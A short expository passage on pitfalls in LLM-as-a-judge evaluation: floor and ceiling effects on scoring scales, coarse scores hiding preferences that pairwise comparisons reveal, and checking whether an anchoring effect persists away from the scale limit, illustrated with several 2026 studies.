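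The bottom of a scale can cause similar problems. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them, by comparing conversations that invite this behavior with control conversations. One judge gave the control conversations an average score of 0.289, while another rarely gave a 0 and averaged 1.207. The higher baseline shrank or reversed the differences between the two kinds of conversation, most of all for the Claude models, which had the lowest scores under the first judge. In one set of 24 tests, the number of significant results fell from 22 to 12. The order of the chatbots hardly changed, so the ranking was much more reliable than the effect sizes. *CoMPASS* attributes the second judge's behavior to its overly broad application of one clause in the scoring instructions, which suggests that a rubric's wording can create a floor.

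A limited or coarse scoring scale can also hide a preference that direct comparisons reveal. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges of recorded speech. Making a recording louder did not change one judge's average score, but when the judge compared two recordings directly, it preferred the louder one 59.1% of the time. Another judge gave the same whole-number score in about 85% of cases whether or not a recording had extra silence, yet in direct comparisons it chose the version with extra silence only 6.9% of the time.

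When only scores are available, an evaluator can check whether the effect remains among answers that start well away from the scale's limit. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) used this check in a study of whether earlier scores influence a judge. Scores that started near the maximum of 5 fell more, as a ceiling explanation would predict. But scores that started away from the maximum still fell by an average of 0.227 points (95% CI 0.098 to 0.343), so the ceiling could not explain the whole effect.
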